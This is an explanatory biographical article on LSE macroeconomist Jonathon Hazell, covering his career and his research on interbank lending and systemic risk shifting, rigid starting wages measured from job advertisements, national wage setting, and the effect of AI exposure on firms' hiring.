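# Jonathon Hazell: his career and his research on wages, inflation, and AI and jobs

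## From Cambridge and MIT to the London School of Economics

Jonathon Hazell, who also publishes as Joe Hazell, is a macroeconomist at the London School of Economics (LSE) who studies labor markets. His best-known work, with Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, estimates how strongly unemployment affects inflation in the United States. He and Bledi Taska found that the pay firms offer new hires climbs when unemployment falls but hardly drops when unemployment rises. He also wrote a 2022 paper on artificial intelligence and hiring with Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo. He usually studies questions about the whole economy using finer data, such as individual job advertisements or figures for single US states.

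Hazell studied economics at Pembroke College, Cambridge, and graduated with a first in 2015. In his curriculum vitae, Hazell (2021) lists two Cambridge prizes from 2015, the Adam Smith Prize for the best undergraduate in economics and the Gladstone Prize for the best undergraduate dissertation. He spent part of 2014 at Caltech on a summer research fellowship.

Hazell received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2020. The MIT economists Iván Werning and Daron Acemoglu supervised it, and Jonathan Parker and Emi Nakamura were also on the committee. Acemoglu and Nakamura both became his co-authors. During his doctorate, he worked as a teaching assistant in introductory micro- and macroeconomics, won a 2018 grant from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, and visited the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute in 2019. His job market paper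 was "Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires", according to *Macro Candidates* (2020), a January list of new macroeconomists looking for jobs.

He spent 2020–21 as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, dividing his time between the Griswold Center for Economic Policy Studies and the Julis-Rabinowitz Center for Public Policy and Finance. He joined LSE as an assistant professor in 2021. By then he had published one article, on banking. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had conditionally accepted the paper on unemployment and inflation, and two other journals had asked for revisions of the wage paper and the AI paper.

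Hazell is an assistant professor at LSE, according to his website, whose newest entry dates from October 2024, and LSE's undated staff profile, *Jonathon Hazell*. He teaches macroeconomics to undergraduates and research students. He belongs to two LSE research centers, the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Performance, and to the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a separate network of economists. The Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), in Bonn, made him a research affiliate in May 2023, according to IZA's *Jonathon Hazell*. He is also an associate editor of the *Journal of the European Economic Association*.

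Hazell's research has broadened since his doctorate. In *Measuring The Natural Rate Using Natural Experiments*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2023) used extensions of British property leases to study the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. In January 2024 Hazell discussed that work, along with wages and inflation, on David Beckworth's economics podcast, Macro Musings (2024), and returned in October to talk about the causes and costs of inflation.

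### The thesis, and why banks lend to banks like themselves

The thesis, *Essays on empirical macroeconomics*, has three chapters. The first is the study of pay for new hires. The second argues that unemployment has become less sensitive to swings in the economy because workers now receive a smaller share of national income. The third, on banks, is the oldest. It grew partly out of his undergraduate dissertation, and the Caltech fellowship helped pay for it. It appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, with Matthew Elliott of Cambridge and Co-Pierre Georg of the University of Cape Town and the Bundesbank as co-authors.

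Elliott, Georg and Hazell (2021), in *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks*, found that German banks tended to lend to banks whose corporate borrowers were similar to their own. Textbook reasoning suggests they should do the opposite, so that a slump in one industry does not cause losses on their loans to firms and to other banks at the same time. The researchers used the German Credit Register, a supervisory record of nearly all lending between banks and from banks to firms, for 2006 to 2014. For each pair of banks in each quarter, they measured how far their corporate borrowers overlapped and compared the overlap with the net amount that one bank lent the other.

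Pairs of banks with more similar borrowers lent each other more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity was associated with about 31% more net lending, or €13.8 million. The result held with fixed effects that controlled for anything specific to the lending or borrowing bank in a given quarter and anything constant about the pair. Lending to other banks was substantial, equal to 17% of equity at the average bank and 128% at the 99th percentile.

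Why would banks do this? The paper's answer is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose their stake but no more. In the model each bank owes a fixed debt F to outside creditors, chooses investments, and holds claims on the returns of other banks. The value of bank i is

vᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (pⱼ − β·Dⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of bank j's return that belongs to bank i (every bank keeps a share of its own), pⱼ is the return on bank j's investments, Dⱼ equals 1 if bank j defaults and 0 if it does not, and β is the waste that a default causes, through fire sales for example. A bank defaults when vᵢ falls below F. Shareholders receive vᵢ − F or zero, whichever is larger, and the creditors get the rest.

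Shocks are rare, and each one hits a single type of investment. A small shock exceeds one bank's cushion (the gap between its normal value and its debt), but the system can absorb it if banks share the loss. A large shock, which is much rarer, exceeds all the cushions combined, so at least one bank must fail. Society does best when banks form clusters, with strong claims within each cluster and weak claims between clusters, and every bank holds a different investment.

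In an example with invented numbers that satisfy the paper's formulas, ten banks each have a cushion of 1. A small shock costs 4, a large one costs 12, and each default wastes another 2. The best network is five pairs. Each bank owns a quarter of its own return, a quarter of its partner's, and a sixteenth of the return of each of the other eight banks. When a small shock hits one bank's investment, that bank and its partner each lose 1, which exactly uses up their cushions. Each of the other banks loses 0.25, and no bank fails. When a large shock hits, the pair fails, and each of the other eight loses 12/16 from the shock plus 4/16 from the two defaults, a total of exactly 1, so they survive. The weak links between clusters spread small losses widely, which lets the clusters stay small, but they are too weak to carry a large failure from one cluster to the next.

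Now suppose one bank drops its own investment and copies its partner's. If a small shock hits the investment it dropped, the bank loses nothing, and its shareholders keep 1 instead of zero. If an equally likely small shock hits the investment both banks now hold, both fail. The bank's shareholders get zero, as they would have without the switch, but its creditors, who were previously protected from small shocks, lose 2. A bank that maximized its total value, including debt, would therefore not switch. The paper proves that the best network is stable if all banks behave this way, but it becomes unstable when they maximize shareholder value alone.

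Elliott and colleagues call this behavior systemic risk shifting. Ordinary risk shifting, a much older idea, means that shareholders gamble because creditors bear part of the losses. Systemic risk shifting adds a motive for banks to fail together, because a partner's default costs a bank's shareholders nothing if their own bank has already failed.

This explanation fits the German pattern, but others would too. For example, a bank that lends to carmakers may be a good judge of another bank that does the same. The data show net transfers between banks but not the contracts behind them, and the paper treats its evidence as suggestive. The model also assumes that a bank's debt stays fixed when the bank changes its behavior. If creditors could watch the network closely, they would charge more for the extra risk, which would weaken the incentive, but in practice outsiders see little of who owes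 what to whom. The paper shows that the best network is unstable but does not work out which networks would replace it.

### Wages in a recession, and the Phillips curve

Hazell's later research mostly turned from banks to the older question of why unemployment rises so much in recessions. In most markets, when demand falls, prices fall too, which helps goods continue to sell. If labor worked that way, a recession would lower pay and most people would stay employed.

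Suppose a new worker would bring a firm $1,000 a week and cost it $950. Demand then weakens, and the same worker would bring in only $930. If the firm can offer $880, it gains $50 a week and still hires. If the wage stays at $950, the firm would lose $20 a week, so it doesn't advertise the job. When enough firms are in that position, the result is a recession with many people out of work and few job openings. When demand for labor falls but pay does not, economists call it downward wage rigidity. The rigid wage is usually the nominal wage, which is pay before any adjustment for inflation. Inflation can therefore reduce what workers' pay buys even when employers don't cut it. If prices rise 3% and the nominal wage stays the same, it buys about 3% less.

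Whose wage is rigid also matters. A firm deciding whether to add a worker compares what that worker would produce with what they would cost, so the pay of existing staff has little bearing on the decision. In *Posted Wage Rigidity*, a poster from Hazell's doctoral years, Hazell and Taska called wage rigidity the leading theory of why unemployment rises in recessions. They identified the wage for new hires as the important one and noted that earlier empirical work had reached no consensus on its rigidity. Pay for new hires is hard to study because the people hired in a slump, and the jobs they take, differ from those in a boom.

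The Phillips curve links the same labor market to prices. It takes its name from A. W. Phillips, himself an LSE professor, who in 1958 plotted nearly a century of British data and found that wages had grown faster in years when unemployment was low. When workers are scarce, firms bid up pay, their costs rise, and they pass some of the increase on to customers. The modern version relates unemployment to price inflation and makes allowance for the inflation that people expect, because firms and workers who foresee 5% inflation will build it into prices and pay whatever the state of the labor market. In its simplest form:

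inflation = expected inflation − κ × (unemployment − its normal rate) + other shocks

The slope of the Phillips curve, κ, is how much inflation falls when unemployment rises by one percentage point, other things equal. If κ is 0.5, lowering inflation by one point takes two extra points of unemployment. If κ is 0.1, it takes ten, unless expected inflation also falls. A central bank that raises interest rates to slow inflation therefore wants to know how large κ is.

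κ is hard to estimate because expectations move at the same time as unemployment. A shock such as a jump in oil prices can also push inflation and unemployment up together, which hides or even reverses the relation in the raw figures. Many economists think the curve has become flatter over recent decades, but they disagree about why. Wage rigidity may partly explain it, since firms have less room to cut prices if pay does not fall when unemployment rises.

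### The Burning Glass data

Hazell needed records of individual jobs to see what firms offer new hires, and he found them in job advertisements. Burning Glass Technologies, where Taska worked, collected nearly all the vacancies posted online in the United States. Its software scanned about 40,000 websites, including job boards and companies' own pages, and removed duplicates. It then recorded the occupation, employer, location and required skills from each advertisement.

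Official surveys can count vacancies, but they seldom show what a given employer wants from applicants. With the Burning Glass data, an economist can follow one company's advertisements in one city from year to year and see whether the company changes the skills it asks for or the pay it offers for the same job title. Hazell used the data to study pay in his work with Taska and skills in the paper on AI.

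Only some of the advertisements are useful for the wage research, because many employers do not state the pay. The dataset on the poster, which Hazell and Taska built from job titles and posted wages (the pay stated in a job advertisement), covered about 10% of US vacancies since 2010. Employers who post a wage may differ from those who prefer to negotiate one, and the final contract may not match the posted wage. The data also exclude jobs that firms fill by word of mouth or with a sign in the window.

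The Burning Glass data cover 2007 and then 2010 onward, so they miss 2008 and 2009, the worst of the financial crisis and the years that someone studying wage cuts would most want to examine. Evidence on how pay behaves when unemployment rises has to come from later downturns, or from parts of the country where the labor market weakened while the rest recovered.

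## How firms set wages: evidence from job advertisements

In 2018 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth gave Hazell a $15,000 grant to study pay for new hires, a project he and Taska first called "Posted Wage Rigidity". The next year the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of the job market version in *My favorite job market paper so far this year* (2019). Hazell and Taska revised the paper for several years after Hazell's thesis. In September 2024 Hazell, by then at LSE, announced that the *American Economic Review* had conditionally accepted it, and Hazell and Taska's *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (2025) appeared there in December 2025. The detailed results come from an October 2023 version with the same title and abstract, which Hazell and Taska (2023) revised for the journal's referees.

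### Why starting pay matters for hiring

In standard models of hiring, a firm pays to advertise a job and weighs that cost against the gain from filling it. Firms keep adding vacancies until the two balance:

cost of a vacancy = chance of filling it × (value of the new worker's output − value of the new worker's pay)

Both values cover the whole time the firm expects the worker to stay. The pay of existing staff doesn't affect the decision, because the firm owes it whether or not it hires. If every current employee earns $20 an hour but the firm can hire the next person at $18 and keep them near that level, hiring has become cheaper even though nobody's pay has fallen. Economists already had plenty of evidence that employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, but it could not settle how pay affects hiring.

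The firm's gain from a new worker is usually small compared with what the worker produces, so a small change in demand can change that gain a lot. The worker in the earlier example would bring in $1,000 a week and cost $950. If demand falls by 2%, the worker brings in $980, and the firm's gain falls from $50 to $30, a drop of 40%. If starting pay also fell by 2%, to $931, the gain would be $49, and the firm would have nearly as much reason to hire as before. In 2005 the economist Robert Shimer showed that a standard version of the model produces much smaller swings in unemployment than the United States has. Later researchers matched the real swings by adding rigid wages. In some models where employed people keep looking for better jobs, however, the pay of existing staff matters more than starting pay.

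### Comparing a job with itself

Earlier researchers mostly relied on surveys of workers, which record what a new hire earns but not the exact job or employer. They therefore studied average pay across all new hires, and that average can change even when no employer changes what it pays.

Imagine a town where employers hire 50 engineers at $40 an hour and 50 cashiers at $16. The average new hire earns $28. In a recession, employers hire only 20 engineers and 40 cashiers, at the same pay as before. The average drops to $24, or by 14%, although no employer has cut pay. Now suppose instead that every employer cuts starting pay by 10%, to $36 and $14.40, but that the recession hits shops hardest, so employers hire 40 engineers and 20 cashiers. The average rises to $28.80. In symbols, with sᵢ for the share of hires in job i and wᵢ for its pay:

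change in average pay ≈ Σᵢ sᵢ × (change in wᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ × (change in sᵢ)

Only the first sum measures what employers do to pay. The second measures the changing mix of jobs.

Hazell and Taska removed the effect of the mix of jobs by following individual jobs. They defined a job as one job title at one company in one zip code, with pay quoted over the same period, such as by the hour. They then compared the wages in successive advertisements for each job. For example, CentraCare Health System in St. Cloud, Minnesota, advertised for a health unit coordinator in 21 quarters over seven years. The hourly wage changed only occasionally, and it rose each time. A survey of workers can't easily show how pay for new hires in the same job changes, because most people are hired into a given job only once.

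When Hazell and Taska repeated their analysis with average wages, the standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, were about 20 times larger. The mix of jobs fluctuated a lot between 2010 and 2020, but it did not shift systematically toward low-paid work when unemployment rose. These fluctuations mainly made average wages too noisy to show whether pay was rigid.

### Pay goes up more easily than it comes down

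The study started with 257 million online advertisements from January 2010 to June 2020. Only 46 million stated pay, and 17 million of those gave a single wage instead of a range. Hazell and Taska also needed each advertisement to identify the job title and workplace, and each job to be advertised in at least two quarters. That left about 3 million observations, equivalent to 0.8% of US vacancies, but they covered almost every occupation and county.

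A job's posted wage is visible only in quarters when the employer advertises. Hazell and Taska therefore assumed that, within each broad occupation, the chance of a wage change was the same every quarter, and estimated the chance that best fitted the advertisements. It was about 17%, so a posted wage typically lasted a little over five quarters. The chance of a rise was 12% and the chance of a cut was 4%, and cuts made up about 23% of all changes. Small raises were common and small cuts were rare, as one would expect if something stops employers from lowering pay.

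Another possible explanation is that an employer who starts with too low a wage may fail to fill the job and then raise the wage, whatever the state of the economy. If so, wage increases should be more common after advertisements that stayed up for a long time. Hazell and Taska found little difference in how common they were after long and short postings.

They then asked how posted wages respond to unemployment in the employer's state:

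% change in posted wage = β × (change in unemployment) + δ × (change in unemployment, if it fell) + fixed effects for the period

The fixed effects remove nationwide changes, so the estimates compare states over the same period. Hazell and Taska estimated β at −0.05 and δ at −1.68. When unemployment rises by one percentage point, only β applies, and the posted wage falls by 0.05%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When unemployment falls by one point, both terms apply, and the wage rises by 1.73%. For a job advertised at $20 an hour, these changes are a one-cent cut and a raise of about 35 cents. If the two responses are forced to be equal, the estimate is 0.65% per percentage point of unemployment.

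Pay adjusted for inflation behaved similarly. Using regional prices excluding housing, Hazell and Taska found that pay fell by 0.15% when unemployment rose by one percentage point and grew by about 1.2% when unemployment fell by one point. When they included housing, the rise was about 0.5%.

The pandemic complicates these results. The sharpest rise in unemployment in the sample, by far, came in spring 2020, when fear of disease also kept some people from working. If workers become scarce, wages can stay up even if employers are free to cut them. Hazell and Taska tried several ways of isolating changes in employers' demand for labor. The table gives the implied change in posted wages.

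| Test | Unemployment up one point | Unemployment down one point |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main estimate | −0.05% | +1.73% |
| Controls for the pandemic's effect on labor supply | −0.08% | +1.72% |
| Demand predicted from each state's mix of industries | −0.45% | +2.92% |
| Only occupations that people can do from home | −0.05% | +1.40% |
| Only industries thought to face demand shocks | −0.02% | +1.74% |
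| Oil-price swings, before 2020 | +1.47% | +1.66% |
| Main method, before 2020 | −0.33% | +1.71% |

The oil-price estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence, but the others support the same conclusion. Before 2020, posted wages fell by 0.33% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, a small effect but statistically distinguishable from zero. So in ordinary downturns, starting pay falls very little rather than not at all.

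The pattern also did not hold after the main sample ended. From July 2020 to March 2021, wage growth was higher and was either unrelated or positively related to changes in unemployment. Hazell and Taska suspect that labor supply had become more important by then. Their explanation is plausible, but it limits their main result to the pandemic's contraction and excludes the recovery.

### Posted wages and wages paid

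The result would be misleading if employers bargain new workers down from the posted wage in a recession. Hazell and Taska used an earlier survey by Robert Hall and Alan Krueger to sort occupations by how often new hires bargain. Posted wages were about equally rigid in all the groups. Where workers accept the posted wage without bargaining, the wage they receive must be rigid too. The check is less informative about occupations where bargaining is common, because the wages workers receive there could be flexible even if posted wages are rigid.

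They also compared their data with the Current Population Survey, a representative government survey of workers. Where a state's average posted wage was 1% higher, the survey's average wage for new hires was about 1.06% higher. Individual observations fit this pattern only loosely, partly because wages in surveys are noisy. The sample had too few healthcare jobs and too many in transportation and retail, but reweighting occupations to correct for this hardly changed the results.

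Employers might also stop stating pay when they expect to bargain, but the share of vacancies with a posted wage did not change as unemployment rose or fell. A harder problem is that some employers stop advertising in a slump. If only thriving workplaces keep advertising, and they pay well, wages will look more rigid than they are. Following the same job over time removes lasting differences between workplaces. To deal with temporary differences, Hazell and Taska matched the advertisements to employment records from the business data firm Dun & Bradstreet, estimated how likely each job was to advertise, and controlled for that likelihood. The wage response to rising unemployment stayed near zero, and the response to a one-point fall shrank from 1.84% to 1.48%. The correction relies on strong assumptions, including that a workplace's past employment affects its wages only through its productivity.

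The finding may not hold in every recession. Kurmann and McEntarfer (2019), in *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity in the United States*, studied the wages that employers in one large state actually paid. About 20% of people who stayed in their jobs took a pay cut in a normal year, and 30% did during the Great Recession, which began before Hazell and Taska's data did. These figures cover only existing staff, but they show that pay cuts can become much more common in a severe slump.

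In Britain, Schaefer and Singleton (2017) also tracked individual jobs and found that inflation-adjusted hourly pay for new hires fell by 2.8% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. They concluded that models with rigid labor costs for new hires do not help explain unemployment. Inflation may explain some of the difference from the American result, but Hazell and Taska found inflation-adjusted pay rigid too, so the two countries may really differ.

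### What rigid pay does to unemployment

If pay rises easily but hardly falls, unemployment should respond more to a fall in labor demand than to a rise. In the thesis, Hazell explored this with a model, fitted to the advertisement data, in which firms and workers bargain over pay but pay does not fall easily. In the model, unemployment was twice as sensitive to a fall in labor demand as to a rise after a recent expansion, but equally sensitive to both after a recent contraction.

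The recent past matters because it determines whether pay is already too high. Suppose an expansion has raised the wage for a job to $20 an hour, which is what the employer would freely choose. If demand improves, the wage rises to $20.50, which uses up part of the gain and limits the increase in hiring. If demand weakens, the employer would prefer to pay $19.50 but still pays $20, so hiring drops by more.

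Now suppose a recession has lowered the wage the employer would choose to $18, while the actual wage remains at $20. A partial recovery raises the preferred wage to $19. The employer still has no reason to raise pay, so it responds only by hiring more. If demand weakened further instead, pay would stay at $20 and hiring would fall. Hiring therefore responds about equally to rises and falls in demand.

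In an earlier version of *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, Hazell and Taska (2020) reported the same pattern in the advertisements. Falling unemployment had little effect on starting pay soon after a contraction. They suggested this could explain why American pay grew so slowly early in the recovery from the Great Recession.

The predicted effect on unemployment depends heavily on the model. In the November 2020 version, Hazell and Taska used an extension of the standard search model in which unemployment responded almost four times as much to negative shocks as to positive ones. The main text of the October 2023 version contains no such model, and the published abstract does not mention one. The fourfold difference is a prediction from a model fitted to wages, while the published claim is about wages themselves.

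The wage evidence also doesn't explain why employers avoid cutting starting pay. One possible reason is fairness, since staff may resent a newcomer who earns less, or more, for the same work. This would fit with pay changing rarely for both new hires and existing workers. Another possible reason is that some employers don't set pay locally.

### One wage for the whole country

Hazell and Taska studied that possibility with Christina Patterson of the University of Chicago and Heather Sarsons of the University of British Columbia. In the usual model of a firm with many locations, each branch pays its workers a fraction of what they bring in locally:

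local wage = markdown × value of what one more worker produces there

The markdown is below 1 because employers have some power to hold pay down, and its size depends on how readily workers would leave. With a markdown of 0.8, a branch where one more technician brings in $25 an hour pays $20, and a branch where one more brings in $20 pays $16. A firm that sets wages nationally pays both technicians the same.

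*National Wage Setting* (Hazell, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) found that firms often offer the same wage for the same job in different places. It used Burning Glass advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that stated a single wage, about 2% of US vacancies. When a firm advertised the same job in different places, 40–50% of the postings offered the same wage. An earlier draft put the figure at 30–40%.

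A firm may pay identical wages in different places without having a national policy, because its branches face similar conditions or because managers separately choose the same round number, such as $18. Hazell and colleagues found that pay within a firm varied little with local prices, even when the firm operated in both cheap and expensive areas. Pay rises were also more closely tied to the firm than to the region, although company-wide success could cause that.

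Their most direct test used events that pushed up wages in only one place. Suppose a company pays its technicians $18 in both Denver and Tulsa, and competition for workers then forces it to pay more in Denver. If it has a single national wage, it must also raise pay in Tulsa, but if the equal wages were a coincidence, it has no reason to. After such events, firms did raise pay at their unaffected locations, but only for jobs that had previously paid identical wages across locations. That result is hard to explain by coincidence or by the company doing well overall.

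Hazell and colleagues conservatively estimate that 40% of firms with several locations set wages nationally. Firms make the choice job by job, so the same company may pay its accountants one national wage and its drivers local ones. Jobs with a national wage pay more than similar jobs without one, even in expensive cities. In a survey, human resources managers cited recruiting across the country, simpler management and norms of fairness as reasons for setting wages nationally. According to the researchers' model, if these firms set wages locally, pay would vary by a median of 6.1% between locations, and profits would be 3–5% higher unless national wages bring benefits such as greater productivity.

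Posted wages have limits here too, because smaller firms and lower-paid occupations are somewhat more likely to state a single wage. Hazell and colleagues therefore also used government records for 27 states that link workers to employers. These records cover firms that never post wages and show what people earned, but they have little information on hours, so hourly pay is hard to measure. Hazell, Patterson and colleagues (2025) put these linked records first in the version of *National wage setting* that the *American Economic Review* accepted, and wrote of "near-identical" wages. They also described national wage setting more cautiously, as firms making pay more equal across places than the usual model predicts.

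When firms set wages nationally, a shortage of workers in one city can raise pay in distant places with no shortage. In a region where demand is weak, pay stays tied to the rest of the country, so employers have less scope to respond by adjusting wages. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, national wage setting makes regional pay more rigid but reduces nationwide wage inequality by roughly 5% by raising pay in low-wage areas, where employment also rises. Higher pay can increase employment when employers have been holding pay down, because it attracts more workers.

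National wage setting complicates the earlier comparison between states. A company that sets one wage nationwide might not cut pay when only Ohio is in a slump, but might cut it in a national recession. If so, comparing states would exaggerate how rigid pay is in a national downturn. Hazell and Taska also estimated the relationship without period fixed effects, so that nationwide swings were included, and still found that pay did not fall when unemployment rose. This is some evidence that pay is rigid in national downturns too, but the only national recession in their data was the unusual one of 2020.

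### A smaller share for workers, and steadier unemployment

The second chapter of Hazell's thesis is about the labor share, the share of national income that goes to workers, which has fallen since the 1980s in the United States and much of the world. In his models, the fall in the US labor share from its peak to its lowest point made unemployment 30% less sensitive to swings in labor demand.

As a rough illustration, if a worker brings in $1,000 a week and the firm keeps $50, a 2% fall in demand removes $20, or 40% of the firm's gain from hiring. If workers receive a smaller share and the firm keeps $100, the same fall removes only 20% of the gain, so the firm has less reason to stop hiring. Hazell found that unemployment becomes less sensitive to such falls in demand whether the labor share drops because owners collect more profit of this kind or because firms use more capital.

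He tested the idea by comparing regions within the same industry. Where workers received a smaller share of income, the local labor market reacted less to the national business cycle. In states where the labor share fell after reforms, he found that unemployment also became less sensitive to the national cycle. These comparisons support the direction of the effect, but the 30% figure comes from the models. Hazell still listed the chapter as a working paper in his 2021 CV.

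## The 2022 paper on AI and jobs

Hazell wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* with Acemoglu, Autor and others, separately from his thesis. It came out as a working paper in December 2020, seven months after his doctorate, and in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in April 2022. The team used job advertisements to study whether American employers whose work was suited to AI were hiring fewer people. These employers advertised fewer non-AI jobs, especially after 2014, but the team found no drop in employment across whole industries or occupations.

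Acemoglu, one of Hazell's two doctoral supervisors, had already written about automation with Autor, of MIT, and with Restrepo, then at Boston University. Hazell and Taska had used the Burning Glass data to study pay, and Taska provided comments and access to the data for the 2022 paper, according to its acknowledgments. This earlier work suggests that Hazell may have brought experience with the data and his coauthors the theory. Hazell's CV lists an artificial intelligence conference at the National Bureau of Economic Research among his 2020 presentations. IBM and Accenture helped fund Acemoglu and Autor, and Google also supported Acemoglu.

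### Finding AI in job advertisements

In 2020 there were few statistics on which firms used AI, so the team looked for evidence in job vacancies, since companies that use machine learning often need people to build or run the systems. The researchers counted a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it asked for at least one of about 30 skills, such as computer vision, neural networks or machine translation. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) reported in *AI and Jobs*, the slides for a talk at MIT, that these vacancies rose from 0.1% to 0.6% of the total by 2018. Most of the growth came after 2015. The count misses companies that buy AI services without hiring specialists.

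The simplest next step would be to check whether firms that hired AI specialists then hired fewer other people. But a firm that is doing well may hire more of everyone, which would make AI look good for jobs even if it replaced some workers. The team therefore estimated how much of each workplace's work AI could do, using the jobs it had advertised in 2010–12, before the surge:

AI exposure of an establishment = Σ (occupation's share of its vacancies × occupation's AI score)

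The paper defines an establishment as all the vacancies of one firm in one local labor market. Suppose claims handlers score 0.9 and drivers 0.1. An insurance office whose job ads are 80% for claims handlers and 20% for drivers has an exposure of 0.74. A delivery depot with the opposite mix has an exposure of 0.26.

The scores came from three indices that other researchers had built. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took nine areas where AI had improved since 2010, such as image recognition, and asked online workers how relevant each was to 52 human abilities. They then scored each occupation by how much it relies on those abilities. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with job descriptions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used a 23-item checklist to judge which tasks suited machine learning, including some that AI could not yet do.

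Some common jobs score differently across the indices. Office and administrative work scores high on Felten and colleagues' index but low on Webb's, and professional jobs score low on the checklist.

The team compared each establishment's vacancies in 2010–12 with those in 2016–18. They left out the information sector and professional and business services, which mostly supply AI to others, so that the results would describe firms that use AI. They reported results per standard deviation of exposure. This is a large difference, roughly the one between finance and mining.

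### Why AI could raise or lower hiring

The paper's model treats a workplace's output as the product of many tasks. When AI becomes the cheaper way to do some of them, people lose that work. But the workplace's costs also fall, and if it cuts its prices it may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. The change in its employment of workers other than AI specialists is:

% change in non-AI employment = [−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π] × AI exposure

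The −1 at the start is the displacement effect, the loss of tasks to AI. The rest of the bracket is the productivity effect, where π is the average cost saving on the tasks that AI takes over, ρ is the share of a cost reduction that the firm passes on in its price, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. The formula subtracts 1 from ε × ρ because each unit now takes less spending to produce, so the firm spends more on the remaining work only if sales grow faster than costs fall.

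Suppose AI can do 10% of the tasks at the insurance office for 30% less, and the office passes the whole saving on to customers. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, the bracket equals −1 + (2 − 1) × 0.3, or −0.7, and employment falls by 7%. If the same price cut raises sales by 5%, the bracket equals +0.2, and employment rises by 2%.

The formula assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes within a task. AI might instead make people more productive at the task, as when a radiologist uses software that reads scans, and this could also raise hiring. An increase in hiring at exposed workplaces would therefore have had two possible explanations. A decrease is easier to interpret, because it suggests that neither effect was strong enough to outweigh displacement.

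### More AI jobs, fewer other jobs

On Felten and colleagues' index, one extra standard deviation of exposure went with about 16% more growth in AI vacancies and about 14% less growth in other vacancies. When the team compared establishments of the same firm, the fall in other vacancies was about 5%. The results depend heavily on the index and the comparison:

| Index | AI vacancies | Other vacancies | Other vacancies, within industries | Other vacancies, within firms | Within firms, adjusted for sales and office jobs |
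|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +16.0% | −13.8% | −11.9% | −4.8% | −4.0% |
| Webb | +6.6% | −17.2% | −6.7% | −2.2% | +1.5% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | +3.8% | +7.0% | +2.1% | +1.0% | −3.0% |

The first two columns have no controls. The others compare establishments within the same local labor market. The last also adjusts for the share of vacancies in sales and administrative jobs, because those occupations were already shrinking for other reasons.

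Workplaces exposed to AI also changed the skills they asked for. If an office used to mention bookkeeping in 60 of every 100 advertisements and now mentions it in 40, that counts as 0.2 mentions lost per advertisement. If mentions of data analysis rise from 10 to 40, that counts as 0.3 gained. Acemoglu and colleagues added up the losses and gains across thousands of skills, excluding AI vacancies. The average establishment lost 4.70 mentions per advertisement and gained 6.30. An extra standard deviation of exposure on Felten and colleagues' index was associated with another 0.83 lost and 0.95 gained.

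This turnover was concentrated in fields such as finance, marketing, engineering and information technology. It appeared with all three indices, which makes it the paper's most consistent evidence that work was changing. Among establishments in the same firm, however, the more exposed ones still dropped more old skills than the others but added hardly any more new ones. The team suggested that firms may have added the new skills across the whole company or at headquarters.

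### How solid is the fall in hiring?

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI. Exposure on Felten and colleagues' index had almost no relationship with non-AI vacancies between 2010 and 2014. From 2014 to 2018, when AI hiring took off, each extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with a fall in those vacancies of about 12%, or 5% within firms. The results barely changed when the team controlled for exposure to ordinary software, so they probably don't just reflect older office technology.

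Webb's index fits the timing less well. Without controls, it already showed a fall of 7.5% in 2010–14, before most of the AI hiring. Another concern is that the number of Burning Glass advertisements dipped between 2015 and 2017, while the official count of vacancies did not. The team thought the gap probably arose because the two sources count differently. If the dip affected exposed establishments more than others, it would exaggerate the effect.

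The third index showed no consistent fall, and the team gave it less weight because it was poor at predicting which establishments would hire AI specialists. Within industries, higher exposure on this index went with slightly fewer AI vacancies. Giving it less weight is reasonable, since an index that does not predict the use of AI is little help in measuring its effects. Webb's +1.5% is also weak evidence that hiring rose, because his index did not reliably predict AI vacancies with the adjustment for sales and office jobs. The evidence on hiring therefore comes mainly from Felten and colleagues' index.

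The percentages also need care. Many establishments had no AI vacancies at all, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. The team instead used a formula that behaves like a percentage change for large numbers but also works at zero:

growth = ln(y₁ + √(y₁² + 1)) − ln(y₀ + √(y₀² + 1))

Here y₀ and y₁ are the numbers of vacancies in the earlier and later periods. A drop from 10 vacancies to 9 at an establishment counts as a fall of about 10%, but a drop from 10 to none counts as about 300%. Establishments that disappear from the data can therefore strongly affect the average.

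Only about a third of the establishments in the sample still advertised in 2016–18. Some of the others had probably stopped hiring or closed, and Burning Glass may have missed advertisements from the rest. Among those that still advertised, the fall was 8.4% within industries and 3.6% within firms. The second figure has a standard error of 1.86, so it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although the paper describes it as significant at that level.

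Establishments with similar jobs are also not independent pieces of evidence. If something unrelated to AI reduces the demand for accountants, it affects every office that employs them. When an appendix allows for this, the standard error of the 4.8% fall within firms rises from 1.44 to 2.40, so the fall is just significant. The 11.9% fall within industries narrowly misses significance, and neither of the corresponding results with Webb's index is distinguishable from zero.

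A more direct test is whether exposed workplaces cut hiring in the occupations that AI could do. The team found that they did, on all three indices, but decided not to publish the estimates. A workplace that happened to advertise unusually many such jobs in 2010–12 would probably advertise fewer later anyway, and the drop would look like an effect of AI.

Vacancies are also different from jobs, because a firm with high turnover has to advertise constantly just to maintain its size. To estimate employment, the team assumed that 40% of workers left each year and added up the hiring that the advertisements implied. An extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with 7.2% lower non-AI employment by 2018, but with a standard error of 4.66, that estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

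### Firms that adopt AI tend to grow

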